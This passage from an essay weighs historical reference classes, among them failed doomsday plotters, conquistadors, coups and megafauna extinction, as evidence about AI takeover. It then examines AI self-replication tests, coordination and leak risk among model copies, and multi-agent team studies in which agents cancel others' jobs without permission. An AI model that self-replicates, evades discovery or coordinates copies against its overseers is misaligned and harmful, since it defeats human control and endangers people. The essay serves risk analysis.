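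ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* adds that anything capable of causing extinction has either been very improbable historically or has no precedent. The missing middle is therefore good evidence about the weapons people have had, but poor evidence about an AI agent that did nothing visible until it was confident of winning.

Some evidence about past attackers does not depend on our survival. Ćirković and colleagues point out that somebody who knew everything about Earth's history but no astronomy could not estimate the chance of a black hole destroying the planet tomorrow. We can, because we know roughly what is in our part of the galaxy. Similarly, we don't have to infer from our survival that Aum Shinrikyo was unable to kill everyone, because its former leaders have described its laboratories and what went wrong in them. The anthropic shadow is also a small problem for the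 centuries before 1945, when hardly anyone had the means to end civilization.

### Near misses

We can also observe near misses, because people survive them. In the general model of the 2010 paper, each survived disaster raises the estimated frequency of disasters and lowers the estimated chance that the next one will kill everyone. If the record contains no disasters, we learn nothing about how deadly they are. After *k* survived disasters, someone who began with no view about their deadliness should put the chance that the next one kills everyone at 1/(*k* + 2), which is Laplace's rule again.

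The best natural example may be the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. According to one speculative hypothesis, it left only about a thousand people alive. If that is true, we know that a natural disaster can bring humanity close to extinction, and the anthropic shadow did not prevent us from learning this.

Nothing comparable exists for rogue humans, since neither Aum nor RISE came anywhere near causing a global catastrophe. If human attackers had often come close to ending civilization, we should have seen some get much further than those two groups did.

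Nuclear false alarms are a more worrying kind of near miss, although they happened inside governments. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that early-warning systems have produced several, and that terrorists might try to cause one deliberately by breaking into a system or simulating a missile strike. The false alarms are therefore evidence that one route to catastrophe needs no new weapon. If five alarms had each had an even chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been only 1 in 32. We can't attribute the absence of war to the anthropic shadow, because some people would very probably survive even a large nuclear war. Each alarm therefore probably had a less than even chance of starting one.

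But most of those alarms ended because officers or officials doubted their instruments. An attacker who wanted a war would try to overcome those doubts, for example by adding false reports that seemed to confirm the strike. So accidental alarms are a better guide to the risk of accidental war than to the risk from somebody skilled at deception.

### The plots nobody hears about

The list of failed attempts also has a more ordinary bias, because plots that were abandoned or harmed no one are easier to miss than catastrophes with many victims. If Aum had stuck to its ineffective biological attacks and then given up, the list might not include the best-known attempt to end the world.

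These gaps in the record make attempts seem more likely to succeed than they are. Nobody could have forgotten a success, or even a partial success with a million victims, so the missing cases must all be failures or plans that somebody is still working on. If we count two serious attempts, both failures, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 25 percent chance of success. Adding eight unrecorded failures lowers that to about 8 percent.

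The gaps in the record matter more when we ask why people failed. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may be a biased sample, since a successful one might not share their characteristics. Known plots disproportionately involve people who talked too much, recruited an informant or attracted the police, because that is how plots become known. People who quietly gave up on a difficult technical problem rarely leave a court file. So we probably overestimate how often betrayal and arrest stop such plots, and underestimate how often technical difficulty does.

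This bias is weaker for attackers who went ahead. Kaczynski avoided capture for years, but his bombs were widely known. An unusually competent attacker would be missing from the record only if they never attacked or haven't attacked yet. We can be fairly confident that no such person has carried out a very large attack, but much less confident that none has ever wanted to. As Kallenborn and Ackerman say, even a biased sample of failures has some use, because it shows which pitfalls a future attacker would have to avoid.

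## Do other historical comparisons give a different answer?

People who tried to end civilization are only one possible comparison for AI agents. A rogue AI agent would also be a new technology and software. It might act more like a conqueror or a coup plotter than a terrorist, and it might be more capable than any human. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and the base rates for these classes range from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

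Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), we can often classify an event in several ways, and its probability can depend on which we choose. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens. Hájek argues that other theories have versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so calling a forecast a personal judgement doesn't avoid the problem.

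The forum question *By what metric do you judge a reference class* gives the example of making a prediction about a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, comes from Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Josh fits so many classes that we can almost always find one that gives the result we want. One common answer is to use the narrowest class that fits, but for Josh that class contains only him. For a rogue AI agent, it would contain AI agents that had seriously tried to end civilization, and there are too few of those, if any, to give a success rate.

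### Small groups that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked with Katja Grace at AI Impacts, looked for cases in which a small group did bring down a civilization. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés met the emperor, took him hostage and ruled the city through him. He was a rogue agent even by Spanish standards, because his expedition was illegal. When a force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of Tenochtitlán drove him out in the summer of 1520, but he returned the next year and took the city.

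Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons.

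Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world in a few years. It can do so with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies, and little knowledge of the place it is invading, even while its leaders fight one another. He doubts that technology alone explains these conquests. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He suspects that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. So, in his view, an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. He suggests imagining a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers somehow end up in charge.

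The role of local allies matters most for the argument about rogue humans. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so only about 1 percent of his army was Spanish. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Comparing 500 men with several million people is therefore misleading, because Cortés's main achievement was to recruit a local army roughly as large as the Aztec one.

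Cortés's use of local allies weakens Kevin Kelly's argument that a villain who needs many helpers will meet more and more resistance. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, helped him because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs. They did not need to want a Spanish empire, and the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled over them as well. The conquest also weakens Timothy B. Lee's point that a rogue AI would start with a massive material disadvantage, because Cortés did too. But Cortés could offer his allies something they wanted. An attacker that intended to kill everybody would have nothing to offer if it said so openly, so it would have to deceive its helpers much more thoroughly than he did.

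The forum writer Matthew Barnett objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox had spread to the Incas from European settlements before Pizarro arrived. It killed an emperor and then his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons fought a civil war over the succession. On this view, the conquests are better evidence of the danger of epidemics than of what a small advantage in strategy can achieve.

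Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading "three giant history books" on the subject. Afonso had no help from plague or civil war. In Mexico, smallpox struck after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found allies. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 percent of its people keeps less than 10 percent of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. He also thought Afonso was a poor example because Afonso mostly captured trading ports.

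Kokotajlo is right that a few outsiders can topple a much larger state if they find enough allies. But his cases cannot show how small an advantage is enough, because nobody can rerun the conquests with only one of the invaders' advantages. The Spanish had horses, steel armour and guns that were new to their enemies, and disease also helped them. The Portuguese had better ships than their opponents.

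The cases do not give us a base rate either, because we would also need to count similar expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo denies picking convenient examples. He had never heard of Afonso when he started writing, and found him only because he expected there to be a third case. But he was looking for another success. The Spanish did much less well against the Maya, who, like the modern world, had no single emperor to capture, and the Portuguese gained very little in China or Japan.

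Finally, the three men wanted land, trade and people to rule, not the end of civilization. The conquests were a catastrophe for the Aztecs and the Incas, but most of humanity was unaffected.

### People who seized states

Coups often succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent for attempts alone, or 41 percent if conspiracies are counted as failures.

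The other standard dataset comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011). They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which lasted three days, counts as a failure. *Coups and regimes* uses an updated version of their data, in which 245 of 491 attempts since 1950 succeeded, or just under half. None of Venezuela's 13 attempts succeeded, compared with nine of Haiti's 13. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would soon revise the data substantially, so the exact figures may change.

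These rates partly reflect what researchers decide to count. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because these are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. About two-thirds of the 1,259 alleged coups they checked individually did not meet their definition. The rates also depend on when plotters choose to act. Attempts occur in only about 4 percent of country-years (one country in one year), presumably because people who expect to lose usually don't try. An attacker that can wait for a good opportunity should succeed more often per attempt than one that can't, and this could be true of an AI agent too.

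Coups succeed so often mainly because the plotters start with a great deal of power. Powell and Thyne's definition covers only attempts by soldiers and other members of the state's elite, who already command people, have weapons and know the government buildings. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Aum Shinrikyo had 10,000 members in Japan, but it had no military units and could not have ordered any to stand down.

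An AI agent running on a rented server would be in Aum's position or a worse one, while an AI system that helped run an army might be in the plotters' position. Forethought mostly worries about people using AI to seize power, which it warns could happen even in stable democracies, where coups have been rare. But it also considers coup leaders who unknowingly rely on misaligned AI, whose aims conflict with what its developers and users intend. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power from the people they had helped, much as happened to the Tlaxcalans with Cortés.

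Taking one country is still far from taking the world, which no dictator has done. Even the British Empire, the largest in history, held only about a quarter of the world's land. If an attacker had to seize the nine states with nuclear weapons one after another, with an even chance each time, it would succeed in all nine about once in 500 tries (0.5^9 = 1/512). The true chance could be lower, because the remaining governments would be more alert after the first coup, or higher, because each success would give the attacker more resources for the next.

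The absence of a world dictator is weak evidence by itself, since so few rulers have seriously tried to become one. But there are good explanations for it. Rival states tend to unite against a conqueror, dictators die, and, as Forethought notes, even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who might stop obeying. These obstacles come from other powerful people, so a coup leader who is very capable at home still faces them abroad.

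### More capable species

The most alarming comparison is with the arrival of more intelligent species. The blogger Scott Alexander makes it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities.

Alexander imagines somebody defending Cowen by arguing that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Somebody else could reply that intelligent species have given rise to more intelligent successors about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* led to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the rate is "about 100%". Alexander says that members of the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis" and insist that the only way to win is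 not to play. He doesn't endorse either rate, and his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33 percent.

His species example works well as a parody of the other base rate, but it would be a poor basis for a forecast. Some of those predecessors presumably evolved gradually into their successors rather than being killed by them. Different human species also shared the planet for hundreds of thousands of years, and most people outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. The example is weakest on timing, since it gives no reason to think a replacement would take years rather than millennia.

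The effect of humans on other large animals is better documented. According to figures collected in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), about half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived, though changes in the climate may have contributed. Losses were 62 to 80 percent in the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where many animals had evolved alongside humans. If the same applies to AI, it should matter a great deal whether people have time to adapt.

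Large numbers of people exterminated the mammoths over many generations, mostly by hunting for food, and nobody had to want the mammoths extinct. This comparison therefore has little bearing on one AI agent of human ability. It is relevant to the strong conclusion that no AI agent will ever succeed, because that conclusion also covers a future in which very many AI systems are more capable than people.

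### What happens when we combine the classes?

Freitas-Groff has made the most systematic attempt to consider competing historical comparisons together. He collected dozens of historical rates that might apply to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, and grouped them into six classes. For each class he estimated the chance that AGI causes human extinction within fifty years, the share of humanity's resources that it ends up controlling, or both.

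| Reference class | Extinction: lowest and highest estimates | Extinction: weighted average | AI control: weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant species | 0 and 67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6% and 6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 and 58.5% | 2.3% | no estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0 and 0.1% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 and 0.06% | 0.005% | no estimate |
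| Governments and companies | no estimate | no estimate | 20% |

The last column mixes different measures. For inventions, it gives the chance that a major one transforms society, and for AI systems so far, it gives a projected share of the economy. AI control also need not be a disaster, since Freitas-Groff allows that it could increase what humanity can do.

Even within a single comparison, the result depends on how broadly the class is defined. If the class is "humans", the megafauna rate is 50 percent. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has driven another species to extinction, so he divides by eight and gets about 6 percent for "great apes". For "primates", he divides the 50 percent by 450 and gets about 0.1 percent.

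The figures for inventions have the same weakness. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule: after *n* threatening inventions that did not cause extinction, the chance that the next one will is 1/(2*n* + 2). His highest and lowest figures correspond to about seven and about eighty such inventions. The difference comes almost entirely from how broadly "threatening" is defined.

He combined the classes in two ways, giving the most weight to species and the next most to other extinction threats. A weighted arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, gave about a 4 percent chance of extinction by 2070. A weighted geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, gave about 0.03 percent. The two differ so much because large numbers dominate an arithmetic mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, while their geometric mean is 0.1 percent. He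 considers any chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 defensible. For the share of resources under AI control, his range is 5 to 60 percent.

Freitas-Groff calls his analysis a "rough, non-academic exercise" and encourages readers to adjust his results with their own judgement. His estimates from past AI accidents rest on so few deaths that none of the curves he tried fits the data properly. He thinks the estimate from other extinction threats is probably too low, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something pursuing a goal. He concludes that there is a lot of room to argue over which comparison to use.

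He still thinks the exercise is useful, since it shows which classes someone must rely on to reach a given answer. Only the megafauna and defective products give any estimate well above 10%, and the highest figure for products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. A recall is nothing like extinction, so anyone who thinks AI will probably kill us must either rely heavily on the megafauna or have reasons that don't come from base rates.

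One of his figures is close to the lone-attacker record. Adapting a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, he extends a power law to biological terrorism and gets a chance of about 1 in 89,000 a year, or about 0.06 percent over fifty years, that an attack kills all eight billion people. Like the terrorism curves, this estimate extrapolates far beyond any attack that has happened. Giving it 90 percent of the weight and the average for species 10 percent still puts the overall chance of extinction at about 0.7 percent, nearly all of it from the species comparison.

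### What makes one comparison better than another?

A shared label such as "agent", "invention" or "species" is a poor reason to put two things in the same class, unless the things it covers succeed or fail for the same reasons. For example, a chemist who wants to know whether a new white tablet is poisonous would learn little from the long and mostly reassuring record of white tablets, because their colour has nothing to do with whether they are poisonous. A few drugs that act on the body in the same way as the new one would be much better evidence, even if doctors gave them by injection.

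We should judge whether past cases are exchangeable with a new one in the same way, by asking what caused the past outcome and whether that cause would be present again.

| Past cases | What mainly decided the outcome | When AI agents would be similar |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers and small cults | They lacked skill and trusted helpers | An agent has roughly human skill and few allies |
| Conquistadors | They had local allies, unfamiliar weapons and the help of disease | People have reasons to side with an agent and misjudge its plans |
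| Coup plotters | They already had power inside the state, and other forces stood aside | Governments or armies rely on an agent |
| Humans among other animals | They had a large and lasting advantage in competing for food and land | Many AI systems stay well ahead of people for a long time |
| Earlier inventions | People decided how to use them | AI systems remain tools |

The right comparison for the same AI model can change with its situation. An agent that escapes onto somebody's computer is close to the first row, but if an army installs the same model in its command system, the third row becomes more relevant. No single base rate covers both situations, and an average of the rows wouldn't describe either one accurately.

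The lone-attacker comparison still has several advantages. Lone attackers and small cults start without territory, soldiers or legal authority, as an escaped AI agent would, and they have to hide from institutions that want to stop them. They also operate in the modern world, with its police forces, laboratories and instant communication. The Aztecs had never met a European army, whereas governments have been hearing warnings about rogue AI for years. We also know much more about why the attackers failed than about why *Homo habilis* died out.

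It is also the only one of these classes in which anyone was trying to end civilization. Conquerors and coup plotters need a working country to rule, so they have no reason to end civilization, and their success rates may not apply to agents that try to. This advantage is smaller than it seems, however, because an AI might kill us in pursuit of some other goal, as Torres argued. Such an AI might seek power first, as Cortés did, and could offer people real benefits in return for their help.

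The record of lone attackers is therefore the best of these guides to an agent with about human ability, no allies and no position of authority. The coup figures are a better starting point for an agent that a government already trusts.

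## What if the attacker can copy itself?

An AI agent without allies might not need to find any, because it could run more copies of itself. A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Developers create a model by training it, which is very expensive and produces the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can then run as many copies as their computers will hold. A human attacker has to recruit people, who may refuse, reveal the plan or leave. Aum Shinrikyo had so few reliable members that senior leaders drove the trucks themselves.

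If copying solves this problem, the record of lone attackers and small cults is much weaker evidence about AI agents than it seems. But copying would solve it only if it supplied enough helpers and they stayed loyal.

### How many copies could there be?

The best-known estimate of how many copies an AI could run comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagines an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person could do from a computer, but is no smarter than a person. Training such a model takes far more computing than running it, so its developer would finish training with enough computers to run many copies.

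Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one basic calculation. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that each copy uses 10^14 FLOP a second. The computing that went into training could therefore run the model for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

If training an AI took a year, the computers used to train it could then run about 300 million copies at once. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

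The estimate depends on the ratio of the computing used to train the system to the computing needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be a tenth as many copies. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, but he says that using her central figures for both training and running would give even more copies.

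Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a much lower figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that by about 2027, the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run "millions" of copies of it. Each copy would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so a few million could do as much as tens or hundreds of millions of people, which makes his estimate closer to the previous one than the number of copies suggests.

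*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum reply to Karnofsky, raises practical objections. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so a government would probably be paying for the model and might want it for military purposes. (Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the actual cost should be lower.) Another objection is that a manager given a million new employees would have to provide job descriptions and supervisors for them all. Research might be easy to divide among them, but a new product must also go through manufacturing, trials and regulators, which take time however many researchers there are.

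These are good objections to a forecast of sudden economic growth, but they matter less for an attack, which doesn't need hundreds of millions of workers. According to the reply, such large numbers are not critical to Karnofsky's conclusion either. Aum's inner circle had about a dozen people. Even matching its whole membership in Japan would take ten thousand copies, which would need only about one thirty-thousandth of the computers in Karnofsky's example.

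A bigger limitation is that both estimates describe what a developer could run on its own computers. An escaped agent would have only the computers it could rent or take over. The very large numbers therefore apply to a different danger, in which the copies a company is already running turn against it. That would be more like a coup than a terrorist attack, because the attackers would start with access and resources that others had given them.

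### Can models keep their own copies running?

To run a copy, an agent needs the model's weights, chips with enough memory to hold them, and electricity. It has to pay for the chips and electricity or steal access to them. The weights of the most capable models are on their developers' servers and would have to be stolen, but other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The copy then has to keep running after somebody notices it.

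Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how close models were to being able to copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported the first evidence that existing systems could complete the whole process. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled with the identity checks that businesses run on new customers.

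AISI tested newer models in the third quarter of that year. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing, and worst at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access. The tests used simplified settings, and AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world.

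By 2026 the results were more worrying. In May, Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* described a study by Palisade Research, an American group, in which models broke into computers, installed copies of themselves and used those copies to attack other computers. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about self-replication.

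Anthropic published its own tests in October. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) says that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps. It adds that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, struggled to complete the process. But *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks small models may be only months away from copying themselves on small devices, and that such a replicator would be hard to shut down.

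Bonifacic (2026) argues in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that self-replicating AI is a less novel threat than it seems. Computer worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s, and people have usually contained them by fixing the flaws they relied on. Unlike a worm, an AI agent could look for a new flaw after somebody fixed the old one.

Models can now copy themselves under favourable conditions, but nobody has shown that they can keep many copies running while people try to remove them. A model small enough to run unnoticed on a household device is also much weaker than the best models, which need expensive chips that fewer people own and that their owners watch more closely. For now, this supports the weak conclusion, that one agent of about human ability is unlikely to end civilization. But that conclusion assumes the agent acts alone, so it would not apply to an agent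 that could keep thousands of copies running.

### Why identical agents might cooperate

Kevin Kelly argues that a villain who needs more helpers will meet more resistance. This assumes that each new helper might object. If an agent is willing to carry out an attack, an exact copy of it in the same situation should be willing too.

Copies might even cooperate without communicating. Suppose two plotters, A and B, are in separate rooms, and investigators invite each to inform on the other. Each plotter cares only about their own outcome. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

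| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A informs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more by informing (5 instead of 3 if B stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if B informs), and the same is true for B. Both therefore inform and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent.

Suppose that A and B are identical copies with identical information, and both know it. They will make the same choice, so only the results 3, 3 and 1, 1 are possible. A copy that takes this into account should stay silent, because its twin will then stay silent too.

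Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound. Some say A should still inform, because A's choice cannot cause B to do anything. Two copies that reasoned this way would both inform. Identical copies will therefore make the same choice, but that choice may not be to cooperate.

The argument for silence also weakens if the copies are similar but not identical. Let *q* be the chance that B makes the same choice as A. If A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, it expects 3*q* from staying silent and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from informing. Silence is better only if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71 percent. With these payoffs, fairly close copies would be enough, but a larger reward for informing would raise the threshold.

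Copies may not face a dilemma. The table assumes that each one cares what happens to itself. Two copies that wanted the same change in the world, and did not mind which one survived to see it, would have no reason to betray each other. Human groups try to produce this attitude with oaths and indoctrination, but often fail. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* cites the researcher Evan Hubinger's view that the first highly capable AI systems are likely to be all aligned or all misaligned, and that near-copies should coordinate easily. It also cites Kaj Sotala's suggestion that designers would have to build in shared goals and remove self-interest to get the most from such a group. Misalignment can also take many forms, including one in which each copy pursues its own reward.

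### Why they might not

Copies of a model start with the same weights, but each gets its own instructions, documents and history of messages. One might be helping an accountant while another looks for security holes. Developers may also give some copies extra training for particular jobs. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and context as well as its weights, so a message that persuades one copy to join a plot might lead another to report it.

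Being identical can also be a handicap, because many tasks require the members of a group to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of a model were given the same information. Each was asked to get its own job done by choosing one of two servers, without seeing the others' choices. The larger server could finish six jobs and the smaller one two. If seven copies had chosen the larger server and two the smaller one, they would have finished eight jobs.

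Ezaki and colleagues ran this with 24 groups for each of five models. In four of the models, almost every copy chose the larger server, so each group finished about six jobs and the smaller server did nothing. The fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread its requests but sent too many to the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. Nine agents choosing at random, with the best possible odds, would have averaged 7.4 jobs.

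Two of the models did better when Ezaki and colleagues gave each copy a different random number without saying what it was for. With these numbers, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 7.4 jobs. The numbers had to differ. When the whole group got the same number in a separate test, Sol finished 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number.

Identical copies can all stay silent without communicating, because silence requires the same behaviour from each of them. An attack usually requires a division of labour, so the copies would have to agree on one in advance, receive different instructions or send each other messages. That is not difficult for agents that can communicate, but messages leave records that somebody could find.

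### How secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to compare human plotters with copies. His aim was to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have come to light long ago. He assumes that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, and that each member has the same small chance *p* of leaking in a year, whether deliberately or by accident. He also assumes that members leak independently of one another. For a group with a constant number of members, *N*, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

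*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The expression 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that at least one of the *N* members leaks in a given year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance after about six years, when the agency had some 30,000 staff. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, continued for about 25 years after it became unethical. A whistle-blower at the FBI exposed unsound forensic work in a department of about 500 people. Grimes assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The resulting values of *p* ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year.

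Grimes used the lowest value, which most favours conspirators. Even so, to keep its chance of exposure below 5 percent, a group can have at most 2,531 members if it must stay secret for five years, or 125 if it must stay secret for a century. His *Correction* (2016) changed the formula for groups that grow or shrink, but not these results.

The value of *p* is very rough. Grimes counted whole workforces, although most employees probably knew nothing about the secret, and this makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are. He also studied only conspiracies that failed, which makes people look worse at it. His assumption that conspirators' choices are independent, which he makes again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, matters most for AI. If copies' choices are perfectly correlated, either all of them leak or none does, so the group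 is only as likely to leak as a single member, and *N* in the formula becomes 1 however many copies there are. The table uses Grimes's value of *p* and a period of five years.

| Members of the plot | Chance of a leak if members choose independently | Chance of a leak if all make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.002% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 0.002% |

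Each new recruit makes a human plot more likely to leak, whereas an attacker could add perfectly correlated copies of itself without raising that risk. Partial correlation would still reduce the risk a great deal. If there is a 90 percent chance that 100,000 copies all behave alike and a 10 percent chance that they choose independently, the chance of a leak is about 8 percent, compared with 81 percent if they were certain to choose independently.

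A single copy may be more likely than a person to report a plot. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some models might be quite likely to inform on an attacker. If each copy had a one in five chance of informing, a group of 100 independent copies would almost certainly include an informer, while a perfectly correlated group would have an 80 percent chance of including none. Correlation also prevents an attacker from finding a willing copy by asking many of them. A cult leader whom 999 people turn down can still recruit the thousandth, but if one copy refuses, asking a thousand others in exactly the same way is pointless. The attacker would have to change the request until a copy agreed, and the same request would then probably work on nearly all the others.

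Grimes's *p* also includes accidents, and copies would not all have the same accident. One might run on a computer whose owner checks the electricity bill, and another might send a message to the wrong address. His model leaves out investigators, who would have more to find if there were more copies. So copying protects a plot from betrayal much better than from discovery.

### How well do AI agents work together now?

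Two studies published in the autumn of 2026 compared teams of AI agents with a single agent. In both, the teams generally did worse.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) set up teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

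Single agents were more likely than teams to choose safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a team, and more capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

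Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

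*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models from three developers in 77 scenarios where each agent worked for a different user and the users' requests competed for something scarce. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they could not communicate.

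Larger teams had particular trouble. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back one another's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

These results are evidence against the idea that copies of a model automatically act as one mind. Paliskara and colleagues gave their agents conflicting goals, so some rivalry was likely, but Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents that all had the same goals and still behaved differently once they had separate jobs. A harmful plot would need somebody to check that its parts fit together, as a safe computer program does. Poor management badly hurt Aum's weapons programmes, and a team in which most members did nothing would be unlikely to do better.

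But this weakness may not last, because simple changes often removed it. In a variation on the shared-budget task, four agents had to get corrections into a piece of software before a deadline. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 percent of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 92 percent. When the teams had a leader, a list of priorities and an early decision to drop the least important correction, they reached 97 percent. Leaders helped less in the largest teams on the budget task, so what works for four agents may not work for thousands. Still, a rogue agent could appoint a leader and set priorities as easily as a researcher could.

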